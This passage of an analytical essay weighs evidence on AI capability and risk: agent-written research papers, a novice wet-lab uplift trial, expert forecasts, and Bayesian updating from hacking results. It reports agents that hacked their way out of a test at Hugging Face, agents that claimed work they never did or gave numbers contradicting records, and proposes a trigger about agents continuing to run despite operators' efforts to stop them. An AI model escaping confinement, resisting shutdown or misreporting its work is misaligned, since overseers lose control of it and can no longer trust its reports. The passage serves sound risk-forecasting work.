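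Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run the study and base their claim about a chasm on it, so it can't count as separate support for that claim. But other groups have found something similar. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to papers by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of that method's gains.

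How quickly someone can check an answer is a useful but rough guide to where AI will be strong. Owen and Bye's agents did badly even though they had a measurable target. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, although code is usually easy to test. Some open-ended skills are also improving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, though the models mostly failed to pick better questions.

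Loss of control draws on skill in both hacking and open-ended research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used hacking skills to get out of their test, so hacking results are direct evidence about whether a model could escape confinement. People also fear losing control of AI that improves itself, which would require AI to take over open-ended AI research. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Tests of skill can't settle whether a model would try to escape.

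### A laboratory trial that went the other way

Making a biological weapon takes physical work, so good advice may not be enough. In 2025 the best language models outperformed experts on some written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a laboratory.

The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the web and 77 to use the web plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody told them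 how to do the tasks or which materials to choose.

The tasks were proxies for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only four people in the language-model group (5.2 percent) and five in the web-only group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The models helped most with growing cells, where 69 percent of their users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the web-only group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with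 models tended to get further before they failed. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial can rule out a huge effect more reliably than a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it used are also more than a year old, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a beginner. On the other hand, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still far better evidence about laboratory work than Mythos Preview's results on Firefox.

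Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Web only | Web and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
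| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. However, a sample of 17 people is too small to show much about virologists in general.

Forecasters of AI's performance in mathematics erred in the opposite direction. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about four percentage points a year. By September 2026, Kruer was writing about an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. He calls such mathematics the best case for AI, because the theorem defines success exactly and software can check the proof. Forecasters have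 therefore underestimated AI in some fields and overestimated it in others, so it is risky to assume that earlier-than-expected progress in one field means the same in another.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and surveyed them again. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A small change seems right, since the trial was weak evidence about moderate effects and the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices. The forecasters still expected language models to become more helpful, predicting that 7 percent of the model group would succeed if Active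 Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 percent if it did so in 2030.

### Did the hacking results change forecasts?

LEAP's panelists expect AI to have a larger impact than they did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in 2025 and again later to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

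The comparison with 2025 covers only this question about impact, although the headline is about timelines. The new survey also asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. There is no matching answer from 2025, so we can't tell from this whether experts' dates moved. Questions about what other panelists will think are also tricky to interpret, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier LEAP report because of an error involving one.

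The survey opened 13 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement could have affected the answers. But so could other AI developments over the previous nine months, and the institute doesn't attribute the change to hacking. It would have needed to ask the same people the same question in late March and late April to isolate the announcement's effect.

The next survey, from May 19 to June 10, looked directly at harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the public 35. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031:

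0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

They therefore gave roughly a 16 percent chance of a major AI harm by 2031. That is high for a five-year period, but there is no earlier answer to compare it with, so it isn't evidence that anyone revised their estimate.

It is also weak evidence that panelists reason from hacking to other dangers. They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Mythos does appear in the reasons the institute summarizes, but for a different question, about when a major government would restrict a model's release. Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capability had arrived.

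The panel thinks the risk depends heavily on the general pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5 percent if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. Hacking results should change estimates of this risk only as far as they help show whether progress is slow or rapid.

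### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 25 percent chance to the view that AI in general is well ahead of schedule. Those are odds of 1 to 3. Then a model does something in a hacking test that is twice as likely if that view is true:

(1 ÷ 3) × 2 = 2 ÷ 3

Odds of 2 to 3 equal a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40 percent. That is a substantial change, but the reader still thinks the view is more likely false than true.

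It is tempting to multiply again for every further test that the same model passes. This is a mistake, because all the tests depend on one fact, which is whether the model is strong. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance of a strong hacking model this year if AI is ahead of schedule, and 30 percent if it isn't. A strong model passes any given test 95 percent of the time, and a weaker one 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratios are then:

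one test passed: 0.59 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.8

four tests passed: 0.489 ÷ 0.244 ≈ 2.0

The first pass raises the reader's estimate from 25 to 38 percent, and the other three together add only two more points. Someone who treated the four passes as independent would raise the first ratio to the fourth power, get about 11.5, and end up at 79 percent. In this example, no number of tests on this model can push the combined ratio above 2, which is 60 percent divided by 30 percent.

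*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes the same problem in formal safety arguments, where simple ways of combining evidence often wrongly assume that the evidence is independent. A strong result from another developer's model adds more evidence than a fifth test of Mythos Preview, although even that result isn't fully independent, because the leading developers use similar methods.

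A weak link between two dangers shrinks the revision further. Let a be the chance that another danger comes early if AI in general is ahead of schedule, and b the chance if it isn't. If the hacking result matters only through general progress, the move from 25 to 40 percent changes the belief about the other danger by

15 percentage points × (a − b)

For automated programming, a might be 90 percent and b 10. The hacking result would then raise the reader's belief that it will come early by 12 points, from 30 to 42 percent. For biological weapons, where laboratory skill, materials and intent all matter, a might be 30 percent and b 20. The same result would raise the reader's belief that this danger will come early by 1.5 points, from 22.5 to 24 percent.

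Parry and colleagues found a real link of this weaker kind. They asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of the others. The median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold gain in skill only a little more than doubled the risk. Murray and colleagues explain in general terms why this happens. As with losses from hacking, the total also depends on the number of attempts, the success of every other step and the damage that follows. As an illustration, if a third of the outbreak risk came from people whom the models helped and that third grew fivefold, the total would be

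0.3% × (2/3 + 5 × 1/3) = 0.7%

The forecasters didn't break their estimates down this way, but the arithmetic shows how a dramatic gain at one step can have only a moderate effect on the overall estimate.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Thompson's argument. We should expect dangers that consist mainly of programming to arrive earlier, including a model's ability to break out of a computer system. The hacking results justify only a slight change in when we expect dangers from biological weapons, and a new laboratory trial would be far more informative.

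### Setting the terms before the results

People can avoid explaining every result away by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how hypothetical test results would change their predictions about the pace of AI and its effects. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments choose concrete triggers for rethinking their plans. One example is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks.

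LEAP's cybercrime forecasts could be used to set a trigger based on damage. In 2025, victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. That $6 billion gap is smaller than the Binance theft, so a single theft could raise losses from the slow-progress forecast to the rapid-progress one. The 2028 forecasts of $35 billion and $50 billion are more useful because they are further apart, especially if analysts exclude any theft above $1 billion.

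The loss figures in the table come from those forecasts, and the 25 percent for the trial comes from Parry and colleagues' hypothetical. The other thresholds are judgment calls, and people on either side who prefer different ones should state them before the results arrive. A result that falls between two thresholds shouldn't change anyone's view much.

| Subject | What to observe | Should move skeptics | Should move proponents |
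|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | One model attacks ten hardened, staffed networks from the internet by the end of 2027 | It takes over five or more | It takes over none |
| Damage | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028, without thefts above $1 billion | $50 billion or more | $35 billion or less |
| Damage | An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 | It happens | Very little if it doesn't, since experts gave it only about 16 percent |
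| Spread to biology | A larger repeat of the Active Site trial with current models | 25 percent of the model group succeed, against about 5 percent of the others | No clear difference, in a trial big enough to detect a doubling |
| Spread to AI research | Ten more papers by agents, graded as Kirgis and colleagues did, by the end of 2027 | The graders would accept three or more | They would accept none |
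| Spread to loss of control | AI agents keep running for a day or more despite their operator's efforts to stop them, by the end of 2028 | A confirmed case | No case, although outside evaluators had full access to incident records |
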